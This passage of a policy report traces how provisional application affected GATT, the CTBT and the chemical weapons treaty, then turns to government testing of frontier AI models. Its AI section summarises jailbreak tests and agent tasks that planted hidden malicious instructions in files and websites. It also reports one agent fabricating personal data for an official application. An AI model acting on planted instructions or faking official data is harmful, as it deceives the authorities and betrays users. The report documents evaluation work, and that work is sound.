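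The Korean War, which began in June 1950, filled Congress's timetable with emergency business. The administration decided to stop seeking approval of the Charter, though it still supported the Charter's principles. On 4 December, Secretary of State Acheson (1950) told American embassies to keep the decision confidential until the White House announced it. According to the history *From GATT to WTO*, Congress never voted on membership.

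### Starting the tariff agreement early

By then GATT had been operating for almost three years. During the Geneva talks, several delegations had warned that their countries might take a long time to bring the agreement fully into force. The drafters therefore wrote a separate Protocol of Provisional Application, dated 30 October 1947, to avoid delaying the tariff cuts and to give the world "early proof" of their benefits.

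Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States promised to apply GATT from 1 January 1948, provided that all eight signed the Protocol by mid-November. Fourteen other governments also signed. Chile missed the deadline of 30 June 1948 and joined under a special protocol. The United States accepted the Protocol as an executive agreement, the same kind of shortcut it had used for the provisional aviation organization.

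Under the Protocol, governments had to apply Parts I and III of GATT in full. Part I contained the tariff cuts and the duty to give all members any trade advantage given to one country. Part III dealt mainly with procedure. Part II contained most of the rules on internal taxes, quotas and subsidies, and governments had to apply it only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation".

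A government could leave on 60 days' notice, but it had to leave the whole arrangement, not just withdraw some of its tariff cuts. China gave notice in 1950, Lebanon and Syria in 1951 and Liberia in 1953, and no other member ever did. GATT had 37 members at the end of 1959, up from 23 at the start.

### Laws that could stay

The clause on existing legislation let governments join without first changing their laws. Otherwise, parliaments would have delayed the tariff cuts and might have passed laws that the Charter would soon make obsolete. The clause was meant to last only until the Charter took effect. Because the Charter failed, governments could still invoke the clause decades later, and countries that joined after 1948 received the same exemption for laws that existed when they joined.

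In August 1949 the members' chairman ruled that, for the original members, the clause applied to laws in force on 30 October 1947. The members also agreed that it covered only mandatory laws, which officials had no power to depart from, and not laws that merely allowed a government to restrict imports. In a 1957 dispute over German farm imports, several delegations argued that without this limit most members could have claimed a right to break Part II, and GATT might have collapsed.

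| Year | Measure | Did the clause protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Brazilian taxes that discriminated against imports | Yes | Only the Brazilian Congress could change the 1945 law |
| 1952 | Belgian charge linked to foreign systems of family allowances | Not proven | Officials had already exempted a country that did not fully qualify |
| 1984 | American copyright rule favouring books printed in the country | No | Congress had set an end date and then postponed it |
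| 1989 | Norwegian limits on imports of apples and pears | No | The 1934 law allowed the limits but did not require them |
| 1990 | Thai restrictions on cigarette imports | No | The law let officials grant import licences |
| 1992 | American states' rules on distributing alcoholic drinks | Not proven | The United States had not shown that it could not override them |

The American copyright case established that once a government had brought an old law closer to GATT's rules, it could not reverse the change. The copyright rule dated from 1891, and in 1976 Congress decided that it would expire in July 1982. When Congress postponed this date, the European Community complained. The United States was not discriminating more than it had in 1947, but the panel compared the clause to a "one-way street" and ruled against the postponement.

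Members did not have to report the laws for which they claimed protection, so nobody had a complete list. When GATT asked for one in 1955 and 1958, six countries named such laws and seven said they had none. In 1962 Uruguay complained about the trade barriers of 15 countries, and six of them invoked the clause for some of their measures. The clause probably cost exporters a good deal in farm trade, where many of these cases arose, but reporting gaps make the total impossible to calculate.

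The members considered several times whether to replace provisional application with full entry into force. In 1955 they agreed that a government could accept GATT definitively and still keep its old laws. This removed the main legal obstacle, but too few governments accepted on those terms for GATT to enter fully into force. Governments already had the tariff cuts, and full acceptance would have given them little more.

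### From interim commission to secretariat

GATT was an agreement between governments and had no organization of its own. The Interim Commission's staff arranged its meetings, circulated documents and helped with tariff negotiations, because the commission already had an office in Geneva and a head who had overseen the GATT talks. In April 1949 more than 500 delegates and assistants from 34 countries met in Annecy, France. By August they had completed 133 bilateral tariff negotiations, according to *International Trade Organization (Interim Commission)*, a report filed under the commission's name.

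After the Charter failed, *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, called on governments to strengthen the commission because trade had no equivalent of the International Monetary Fund. The members instead proposed a smaller Organization for Trade Cooperation to administer GATT, but this also needed American acceptance and never received it. The United Nations noted in its 1959 yearbook that there was by then "tacit recognition" that governments had abandoned the ITO.

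The commission's original work therefore went unused, because the organization for which it had drafted budgets and regulations was never created. If the negotiators in Geneva had waited for the Charter before applying GATT, the staff would have had little to do after 1949. GATT gave them regular work, and its members took over the costs, sharing them according to a scale of contributions.

The old name remained in use for legal and administrative purposes. In 1957 the organization joined the UN staff pension fund as "ICITO/GATT", the initials of the commission and the agreement. GATT's *Recognition of the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1978) includes a draft agreement that would let a UN tribunal hear the staff's pension complaints. The draft still described the staff as employees of the Interim Commission and GATT, thirty years after the Havana conference.

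This arrangement ended only with a new treaty, which created the WTO. Before the WTO opened in 1995, a preparatory committee worked on its headquarters agreement, financial regulations and first budget, much as the Interim Commission had done for the ITO, and prepared the transfer of staff and property. On 31 January 1995 the WTO's General Council approved the *Agreement on the Transfer of Assets, Liabilities, Records, Staff and Functions* (1995), whose full title names the Interim Commission as well as GATT. The version of GATT that became part of the WTO's rules, the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994), binds members fully and leaves out the old exemption in the accession protocols.

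### Gains and losses

World trade grew rapidly under GATT, although the agreement's provisional status did little to cause this. The arrangement preserved the tariff cuts of 1947 and a staff who knew how to organize further rounds. Members also developed a procedure for disputes in which a panel examined a complaint and wrote a report, and the members decided whether to adopt it. The panels' rulings on existing laws narrowed a loophole even though the agreement was only provisional.

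This was weaker than the Charter's procedure. Toye points out that governments could easily ignore GATT's dispute procedure because it was voluntary, whereas the International Court's rulings would have been binding. Members generally decided by consensus, so the losing side could block the adoption of a report. A 1993 report on European banana imports was never adopted. But losing governments did not always do this. In 1992 the United States let the members adopt the ruling on its alcohol laws and only recorded a reservation.

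The Charter's other chapters fared unevenly. Acheson told the embassies that the UN Economic and Social Council was handling the goal of full employment and had put the Charter's rules on commodity agreements into effect on an interim basis. Governments continued to use the commodity chapter as a guide when negotiating price agreements. Losing the employment chapter mattered less than its title suggests, because negotiators had already sidelined Australia's demand for international coordination of employment policy. On cartels, Acheson promised only that the United States would keep pressing other countries to prevent them. GATT had no chapter on cartels, so its staff had no mandate to address them.

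Poorer countries may have lost the most. In the 1950s GATT concentrated on tariffs for industrial goods, which mattered little to countries with few factories, and it gained a reputation as a "rich men's club". Toye thinks the ITO might have attracted more of these countries, because the Charter gave them more freedom to protect new industries. He also cautions that nobody can say how the Charter would have worked, since the governments that negotiated it disagreed about what many of its provisions meant.

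## Whether early operation brings a treaty closer

People who want verification bodies to start early usually argue that a working system shows doubtful governments that it can catch cheating, which removes an objection to ratification. Critics think early operation makes ratification less urgent, because governments get the data and the restraint of others without binding themselves. GATT's members similarly had their tariff cuts already, so few of them saw a reason to bring the agreement fully into force. Both sides could be right, since governments hold out for different reasons. The US Senate's debates before its votes on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and the CTBT in 1999 are useful evidence because senators gave their reasons in public.

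### The Senate vote on the test ban

President Bill Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997. Daryl Kimball, who campaigned for the treaty, described what happened next in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (1999). Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider the treaty until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, on missile defence and global warming. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had sounded out his colleagues and was fairly confident the treaty would lose a quick vote, so he offered one. The Democrats accepted on 1 October, partly because they feared further delay would be as damaging as a defeat.

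The treaty's supporters soon realised that they did not have the 67 votes it needed. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the decision, but postponement required unanimous consent, and a few firm opponents refused. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it and one voted "present". Only four Republicans supported it.

Lott told the Senate that the treaty had received about 15 hours of debate, and that only the chemical weapons treaty, among recent treaties, had taken as long. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, replied that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had received eight days of hearings and 18 days on the floor, according to the Congressional Record (1999). Kimball blamed the defeat on the rush, on Republican hostility to Clinton and on Clinton's failure to campaign earlier.

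The Senate vote is a poor test of whether a working network persuades sceptics, because little of the network existed yet. The secretariat in Vienna had opened only two and a half years earlier, so senators had to judge a plan, and many did not believe it would work.

Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported several arms control treaties, explained his opposition in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (1999). He said the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons, and that the international system would not fill the gap "even if it is ever fully deployed". He argued that states could muffle a test by using modern mining technology or existing caves. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported a CIA finding that the network could not reliably detect very small tests.

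Lugar also had objections unrelated to sensors. He pointed out that Russia and the United States disagreed on whether the treaty allowed hydronuclear tests, in which a chain reaction starts but releases less energy than the conventional explosive that sets it off. An inspection would need 30 votes in the Executive Council, and the inspected state could close off up to 50 square kilometres. If inspectors found a violation, the penalty would be sanctions, which a permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. Lugar doubted that a new norm would restrain a country that had already broken its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

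Many opponents cared at least as much about America's own weapons. They feared that ageing bombs would develop faults that only a test could reveal. The Republican Policy Committee, quoted by International Information Programs, a US government news service, complained that the proposed alternative to testing would not be ready for a decade. Senator Hutchison argued in a *Senate Floor Speech* that the Senate could ratify only if American weapons would stay reliable and the United States could verify that other countries complied, so even a perfect monitoring network alone would not have satisfied her.

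### Two scientific reviews

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, then examined the technical objections. Eleven experts, including former directors of two nuclear weapons laboratories, a former bomb designer and a former head of the Arms Control Association, wrote its report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Holdren, Agnew and colleagues, 2002). Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* (2002) quotes their conclusion that the main technical concerns were "all manageable".

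Holdren and colleagues assumed a complete network, so they too were partly judging a plan. They concluded that the network would detect any explosion of one kiloton or more with high confidence if the tester made no special effort to hide it, and that a tester who did try could not be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons.

Holdren and colleagues reached this limit by examining methods of concealment, including decoupling, which means exploding a bomb in a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal. They found that only one test, with a yield of about 0.4 kilotons, had ever achieved the 70-fold reduction that critics often cited. A reduction that large would make a one-kiloton test look like an explosion of about 14 tonnes. For larger bombs, the cavity is much harder to build and gas is more likely to escape.

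Mining explosions would offer little cover for a nuclear test. Miners usually set off their charges one after another, which produces weaker seismic waves than a single blast. A nuclear test hidden in such a sequence could have at most about a tenth of the chemical explosives' total yield. To hide a one-kiloton test this way without a cavity, a state would need about 10,000 tonnes of chemical explosives.

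Holdren and colleagues also rejected the argument about ageing bombs. They noted that the United States had used most of its tests to develop new designs and had never seen a need to test its stored weapons regularly. It had relied on inspecting the weapons and replacing parts, and could keep doing so if the laboratories had enough money and skilled staff.

Ten years later, most of the seismic stations were running, and scientists could judge the network's performance. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that monitoring had improved more than experts had predicted in 1999. The network could detect explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world, unless the tester muffled ("decoupled") them. In Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, a tester who wanted no more than a 10 percent risk of detection would have to stay below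 one kiloton even with full decoupling. The council also found that hiding a test among mining explosions had become less credible.

But the council did not claim that the network could detect every test. It judged Russia and China the most capable of testing in secret, and thought that experienced nuclear powers could use tiny tests to check their computer models and modernise their arsenals. Developing a new type of strategic weapon, however, would take several multi-kiloton tests, which the United States and a completed network would probably detect.

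The 2012 review therefore satisfies a senator who wants to catch militarily important cheating, but not one who insists on catching every violation. The two disagree about how much risk to accept, and more monitoring stations can narrow that disagreement only slightly.

| Objection in 1999 | Later position | Could monitoring answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of several kilotons could go unnoticed | Hard to hide by 2012, according to the National Research Council | Yes |
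| Very small tests could go unnoticed | Still true | Only in part |
| American bombs would become unreliable | The United States can maintain them without tests if it funds the work | No |
| Russia interprets the ban differently | The five recognised nuclear powers now share a definition, according to the Arms Control Association | No |
| An inspection needs 30 council votes | Unchanged | No |
| Sanctions would be weak | Unchanged | No |

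The agreed definition has not ended the dispute over compliance. In the alleged Chinese test of 2020, the network recorded a signal, but its data could not establish the cause. Better sensors may produce more such disputes, because they detect more weak events that nobody can explain without an inspection.

The Senate has not voted on the treaty again, despite the two reviews. The number of ratifications by other countries rose from 144 in mid-2008 to 179 in 2026, while the commission added stations. A working network may have encouraged some of these countries to ratify, but none of the new members had nuclear weapons. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, the same number as in 2008.

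### Restraint without ratification

The argument about lost urgency fits some of what happened after the 1999 vote. According to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), most Republican senators wanted the United States to continue its voluntary halt to testing, which had begun in 1992. The day after the vote, Clinton promised to continue it and called on other countries to do the same. Opponents of the treaty could therefore keep much of what it offered without accepting a permanent ban.

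Most other governments also refrained from testing. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, reported that in January 2026 the current period without a nuclear test, more than eight years, became the longest since 1945. North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998.

In 1999 Kimball warned that rejecting the CTBT would deny the United States the benefits of monitoring and inspections. He was right about inspections, but the United States still receives the monitoring data. The National Research Council recommended that Washington support the network "whether or not the CTBT enters into force". American intelligence has better sensors, but much of what they collect is secret. American diplomats can discuss the international data openly with other governments.

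However, this does not show that early operation lost the treaty any votes. It could have done so only if some senators would have voted for the treaty to get the data. The United States' own monitoring was already better than the international network, so the country would have lost relatively little if the commission had withheld its data. Senators also rejected the treaty before the network could offer them much. The voluntary halt to testing, which began four years before the commission existed, probably did more to make ratification seem less urgent.

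China seems to have taken the argument about lost urgency seriously. Aust and colleagues wrote in 2008 that China and some other countries did not want everyone to get the network's full benefits without committing to the treaty. They therefore expected the system to become fully operational only after entry into force. But when China connected its stations in 2014, the United States had still not ratified, so withholding the data had not brought American ratification any closer.

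Early operation may still make it easier for states to delay ratification. Most American political appointees were indifferent to losing their country's vote in Vienna, which suggests that free access to the data weakens the incentive to pay. But paying an annual bill is a much smaller decision than giving up nuclear testing for good, so free access may not affect ratification in the same way.

### A deadline for the chemical weapons vote

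The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force. Supporters had abandoned an earlier vote in September 1996 because they expected to lose. Hungary's ratification the following month meant that the convention would enter into force 180 days later, whether or not the Senate acted.

The Clinton administration used the date to argue that the United States would lose influence if it joined late. The States Parties would elect the first Executive Council in May, and a country outside the convention could not have a seat. Under Article VIII, only citizens of States Parties could work as inspectors or other OPCW staff, so Americans would have no part in inspections while other countries wrote the working rules. The convention also restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that had not joined, which worried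 American manufacturers.

The preparatory commission made this argument more concrete. It had trained inspectors, drafted procedures and rented offices, so senators could see that the organization would start work without the United States. But the pressure came from the date and the rules on membership. The commission had already existed for more than three years when supporters gave up on the 1996 vote.

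The deadline probably helped to force a decision, but it cannot explain the whole majority, because other things had also changed. Bob Dole, who had opposed the convention as the Republican candidate for president, lost the election in November 1996. Clinton also accepted 28 conditions on ratification and won over Lott by promising to withdraw from the convention if other members misused it.

The inspectors also had not proved that they could catch cheating, since they had not yet inspected a real weapons site. Opponents called the convention unverifiable, and later said the same of the test ban. But the senators removed a proposed condition that would have delayed ratification until the president could certify high confidence in detecting violations.

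Lugar supported the chemical weapons treaty but opposed the CTBT. He saw a "stark contrast" between their rules for inspections, because the council must vote to stop a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty but must vote to allow an inspection under the CTBT. He had accepted untested chemical inspectors partly because they had stronger legal powers. A trial of the seismic stations was not decisive for him because it could not change the CTBT's voting rule.

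The penalties for joining late were also limited. Russia missed the deadline, ratified in November 1997 and became a full member. The CTBT cannot penalize the United States, China and the other listed states in this way, because it cannot enter into force without them, and so the first council cannot be filled before they join. Those that have signed, including the United States and China, already have a seat on the preparatory commission and can help to write its rules.

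### Starting without the holdouts

Some supporters have proposed applying the CTBT provisionally among willing states. According to Aust and colleagues, the aim is for signatories to show that the treaty works and that they can verify it, which might convince others to ratify. States had already provisionally applied a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe for considerable periods. But Aust and colleagues concluded that the willing states could not take over the CTBT's existing monitoring stations and would have to pay for their own inspectorate.

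The idea has become less attractive since 2008 because Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only Britain and France now have a ratification in place. The other members would mostly inspect countries that nobody suspects of testing. They might practise on one another, but could not show that the treaty works in the disputed cases.

States that have ratified could also try to bring the treaty into force among themselves. Article XIV provides for conferences on how to speed up ratification, and the first took place in Vienna just before the Senate vote in 1999. The article does not let participants drop a country from the list of states that must ratify, so they would need a new agreement. That agreement would have the same problems with funding and monitoring stations, and the holdouts could treat it as proof that the others no longer needed them.

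Aust and colleagues preferred more modest steps. Supporters could pay their dues on time, help build the missing stations, work on the inspection manual and create a voluntary fund to staff the data centre around the clock. These measures would improve the network without requiring any state to change its legal position, but for the same reason they would put no direct pressure on the holdouts.

In April 2026 Robert Floyd called for a way for China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, AP reported. Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position, and other holdouts may be waiting for the United States to ratify. Joint ratification would address one cause of the deadlock, because none of the three would have to ratify first without knowing whether its rivals would follow.

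Joint ratification would still need 67 votes in the US Senate, at a time when the US government accuses both of the other countries of secret tests. The three governments would also have to agree on what happens if one legislature refuses or delays. The treaty would remain out of force until six other states on the list ratified, though those six would find it much harder to blame the major powers.

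The voluntary checks at test sites that Kimball proposes could begin before ratification. His organization and others suggested them in 2005, when some governments called them premature, according to remarks the Arms Control Association published in October 2026. The checks would address the objection about very small tests, which the network cannot resolve alone.

### How much the cases can prove

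The effect of early operation on ratification cannot be measured, because the cases are too few and the treaties differed in too many ways. The chemical weapons treaty needed any 65 ratifications to enter into force, the CTBT needs 44 particular ones, and Open Skies needed those of several large states. Anyone who compared only the treaties' commissions would mistake the effects of these rules, which the negotiators chose, for the effects of the staff's work.

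Governments that want a treaty are likely both to ratify it and to give its preparatory commission ample money and equipment, so the commission may appear to have caused the ratifications. Decisions on ratification can also affect a commission's funding. Kimball warned in 1999 that the Senate's rejection could lead Congress to cut the American contribution to the network, then $20 million a year.

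Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, make a broader case for building measurement systems first. They discuss cases such as arms control, ozone protection and radio frequencies, and conclude that states often need a shared way of measuring compliance before they can cooperate. They treat the CTBT as a warning that measurement alone is not enough. But they chose a few illustrative successes and failures, not a representative sample. Most of the team also works for a company that is developing particles to cool the planet and would benefit if governments built monitoring systems early.

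The individual histories are more informative than a count of successes. In the Open Skies case, nearly 400 trial flights did not end the deadlock between Yeltsin and the Russian parliament. Parliament considered the treaty in 2001, after the political situation had changed, and its members received an estimate of how much extra information flights under the treaty would provide. The trials may have made that estimate more credible.

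The US Senate has not voted on the CTBT again since rejecting it in 1999. A second vote after 2012 could have shown whether senators who had doubted the monitoring network changed their minds or raised other objections. Without one, the evidence shows that early operation can weaken a technical objection, but not that it can persuade a legislature to ratify.

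## Government testing of AI models without a treaty

No treaty, in force or awaiting ratification, covers frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Several governments nevertheless have institutes that test these models, often before release, with the developers' permission. Nine countries and the European Union also exchange testing methods through an international network.

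### Access by agreement

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. According to NDTV Profit, it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. No British law obliges companies to hand over their models, so its access is voluntary.

The American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The centre and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, have produced 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.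 Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

Giving outside testers access to a model before its release is valuable because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. In an early account of its work, AISI wrote that it had signed a memorandum with the American institute, begun joint testing and carried out several pre-release tests. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

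Testers need more than an ordinary user account, because a public model may refuse to explain how to make a poison, and they then can't tell whether it is able to. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given British testers versions of its models with some safeguards removed, unpublished prototypes of its safeguards, and parts of its internal policy guidance.

Testers also need time, and figures from private organizations suggest they may get little. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days. A voluntary standard for independent evaluators says they often need at least 20. Governments probably get better terms because they can offer developers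 secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, but they too depend on the developer's consent.

### A network of ten members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with a meeting in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged the members to seek consensus on some safety practices, particularly safety frameworks, which are the rules developers use to manage the risks of their own models. The Network has since concentrated on the narrower subject of how to measure what a model can do.

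Its new name reflects this choice. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 the members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled.

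The Network (NAAIMES) published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for independent evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers. It advises them to write down first why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure, then to check whether the test measures that ability and whether its questions may have leaked into the model's training data. It also advises them to compare the software's grades with human judgements on a sample of answers.

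NAAIMES recommends that evaluators comparing models always score answers in the same way, but not that they always use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may adjust their prompts over several rounds if they document every change. Two competent institutes could follow this advice and report different scores for the same model because one was better at drawing out its abilities.

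The document does not cover how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) or studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A government deciding whether a new model is safe to release would need most of these. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

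### The joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in them.

| | First, November 2024 | Second, early 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Knowledge, invented answers, languages | Safeguards in ten languages | Agents: fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed, two in each of two main strands |
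| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and Britain |
| Other members that ran models | Not documented | Australia, Japan | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |
| United States | Took part | Absent | Absent |

The first exercise was a pilot. The three lead institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's scores. They reported results in Swahili and Yoruba, but Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in that analysis, because the report names only the leads.

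For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations or breaches of intellectual property. Others were attempts at jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anyone could download the two models, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest.

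A separate AI model graded the same answers and disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. The model often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

The third exercise tested agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or website containing a hidden malicious instruction. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for one model and 23 percent for the other.

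An agent could lower these figures without doing anything dangerous, since it also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not operate its tools. The tools were simulations, and some agents noticed. One created false personal data for an official application while warning that such simulations must be used responsibly.

Britain led the hacking tests, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office to run two open models on 40 professional-level exercises and 79 other tasks. For the professional-level exercises, they used software written by the American centre, although the United States did not take part.

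### Whether two institutes get the same result

A government can rely on another institute's test only if it expects its own institute would have got much the same result. The chemical weapons commission examined directly whether laboratories' results agreed, using proficiency tests. The Network's second and third exercises were meant to improve methods rather than grade the institutes, but they still offer some evidence of whether the institutes' results agree.

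In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated part of Singapore's test with the same settings on slightly different computing systems. The executive summary by Vij and colleagues doesn't give a figure for how closely the results agreed. Japan reported that jailbreaking attempts in Japanese succeeded 63.7 percent of the time against one model. In the joint analysis, about 50 percent of the Japanese answers in this category were acceptable for at least one model. The gap may not mean that the results conflicted, because the joint figure relied on human reviewers and Japan's probably relied on automated grading.

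Human reviewers also disagreed. In one case, a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection. The French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, and the English reviewer did not. Canada translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts invalid. But more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers.

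The hacking tests avoided most of this subjectivity because an agent either solves the exercise or does not. The three institutes agreed on common baseline settings and ran every task ten times. Each then changed one setting at a time, for example by removing a tool or raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Most changes had little effect, but a higher temperature clearly lowered one model's success rate.

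Repeating the tasks mattered more. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did the same on 39. Two institutes that ran each task once could therefore have recorded different tasks as solved by the same model. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But their main statistical model did not include which institute had run a test, so it could not detect a consistent difference between institutes.

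Two AI institutes could look for such differences by testing the same model separately and publishing both sets of results, much as the Open Skies signatories compared German and French camera targets before their treaty took effect.

The evidence so far suggests that not every member could take part in such a comparison. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kiswahili was the main language of Kenya's contribution. Kenyan experts could spot the errors when they reviewed the answers, but they had little control over the graders. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

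### Washington's request and its reversal

All these exercises depended on the institutes having access to models. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which essentially barred foreign users from both. In September AISI lost access to one of the most important new models, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time the company had left AISI out of testing before a release.

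AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every new American model.

Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's report on the story, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's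 early access to Astra, unless American officials had finished testing it first.

AISI certainly did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch, but the evidence for why comes from press reports. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* appeared on 25 September. Mint wrote that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request", but LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that the request was the reason.

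On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in a speech that the UK had worked with the US government to retain AISI's early access. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

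Bloomberg, NDTV Profit's source, asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

When Iran's seismic station stopped sending data, the test ban commission could use stations in neighbouring countries instead, but AISI had no substitute for an unreleased model. Both companies are based in the United States, which puts it in a similar position to a country hosting many of the network's best stations. Britain solved the problem within weeks by lobbying, but a country with less influence in Washington might have waited longer.

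### How the Network differs from a preparatory commission

The Network and the preparatory commissions all began technical work before any treaty was in force. The Network otherwise has little in common with the commissions, as the table shows for the test ban commission.

| | Test ban commission | The Network |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty to prepare for | CTBT, adopted in 1996 | None |
| Members | 188 signatory states | Nine countries and the EU |
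| China | Member and host of stations | Not a member |
| Staff | Common secretariat in Vienna | National institutes, with Britain as coordinator |
| Money | Assessed shares | No assessed budget in its published documents |
| Evidence | Data from stations in 89 host states | Models that developers share or publish |

The most important difference is that the Network's members have no treaty text, and so no agreed limit on what a model may be able to do. Even if two institutes measured a model's hacking skills identically, their governments could disagree about whether the result was acceptable. Negotiators had already decided what the test ban and chemical weapons commissions would eventually verify, so the commissions' experts could argue about how to do it. The Open Skies signatories had likewise agreed on a limit for their cameras.

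This also frees the Network from waiting for a list of reluctant states to ratify anything, and it could change its name and purpose after one year without amending a treaty. But its members can drop a subject just as easily. The United States helped lead the first joint test and then took no part in the next two, much as it kept its seat on the test ban commission while boycotting the inspection work. The commission's secretariat in Vienna and the other members could continue with shared staff and money, but each Network exercise depends on an institute willing to lead it and pay for the work.

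Without a common secretariat, the institutes also have no shared body of evidence. Every signatory of the test ban gets the same data from Vienna, but each AI institute receives models under its own arrangement with the developer, and membership of the Network does not entitle Kenya or Canada to see what Britain has seen. If the British and American institutes disagreed about an unreleased model, the other members might have no way to check which was right.

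China's absence also limits the Network. Its members can download and test any Chinese model whose developer publishes it, as they did with the European and American models in the second exercise. But they have no shared arrangement for examining unreleased Chinese models, and Chinese officials do not help decide how the members test. The provisional aviation organization could manage without the Soviet Union, but if governments wanted to use the Network's methods to check a future limit on AI, they would first have to persuade China to trust tests its rivals designed.

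## How long verification tools stay useful

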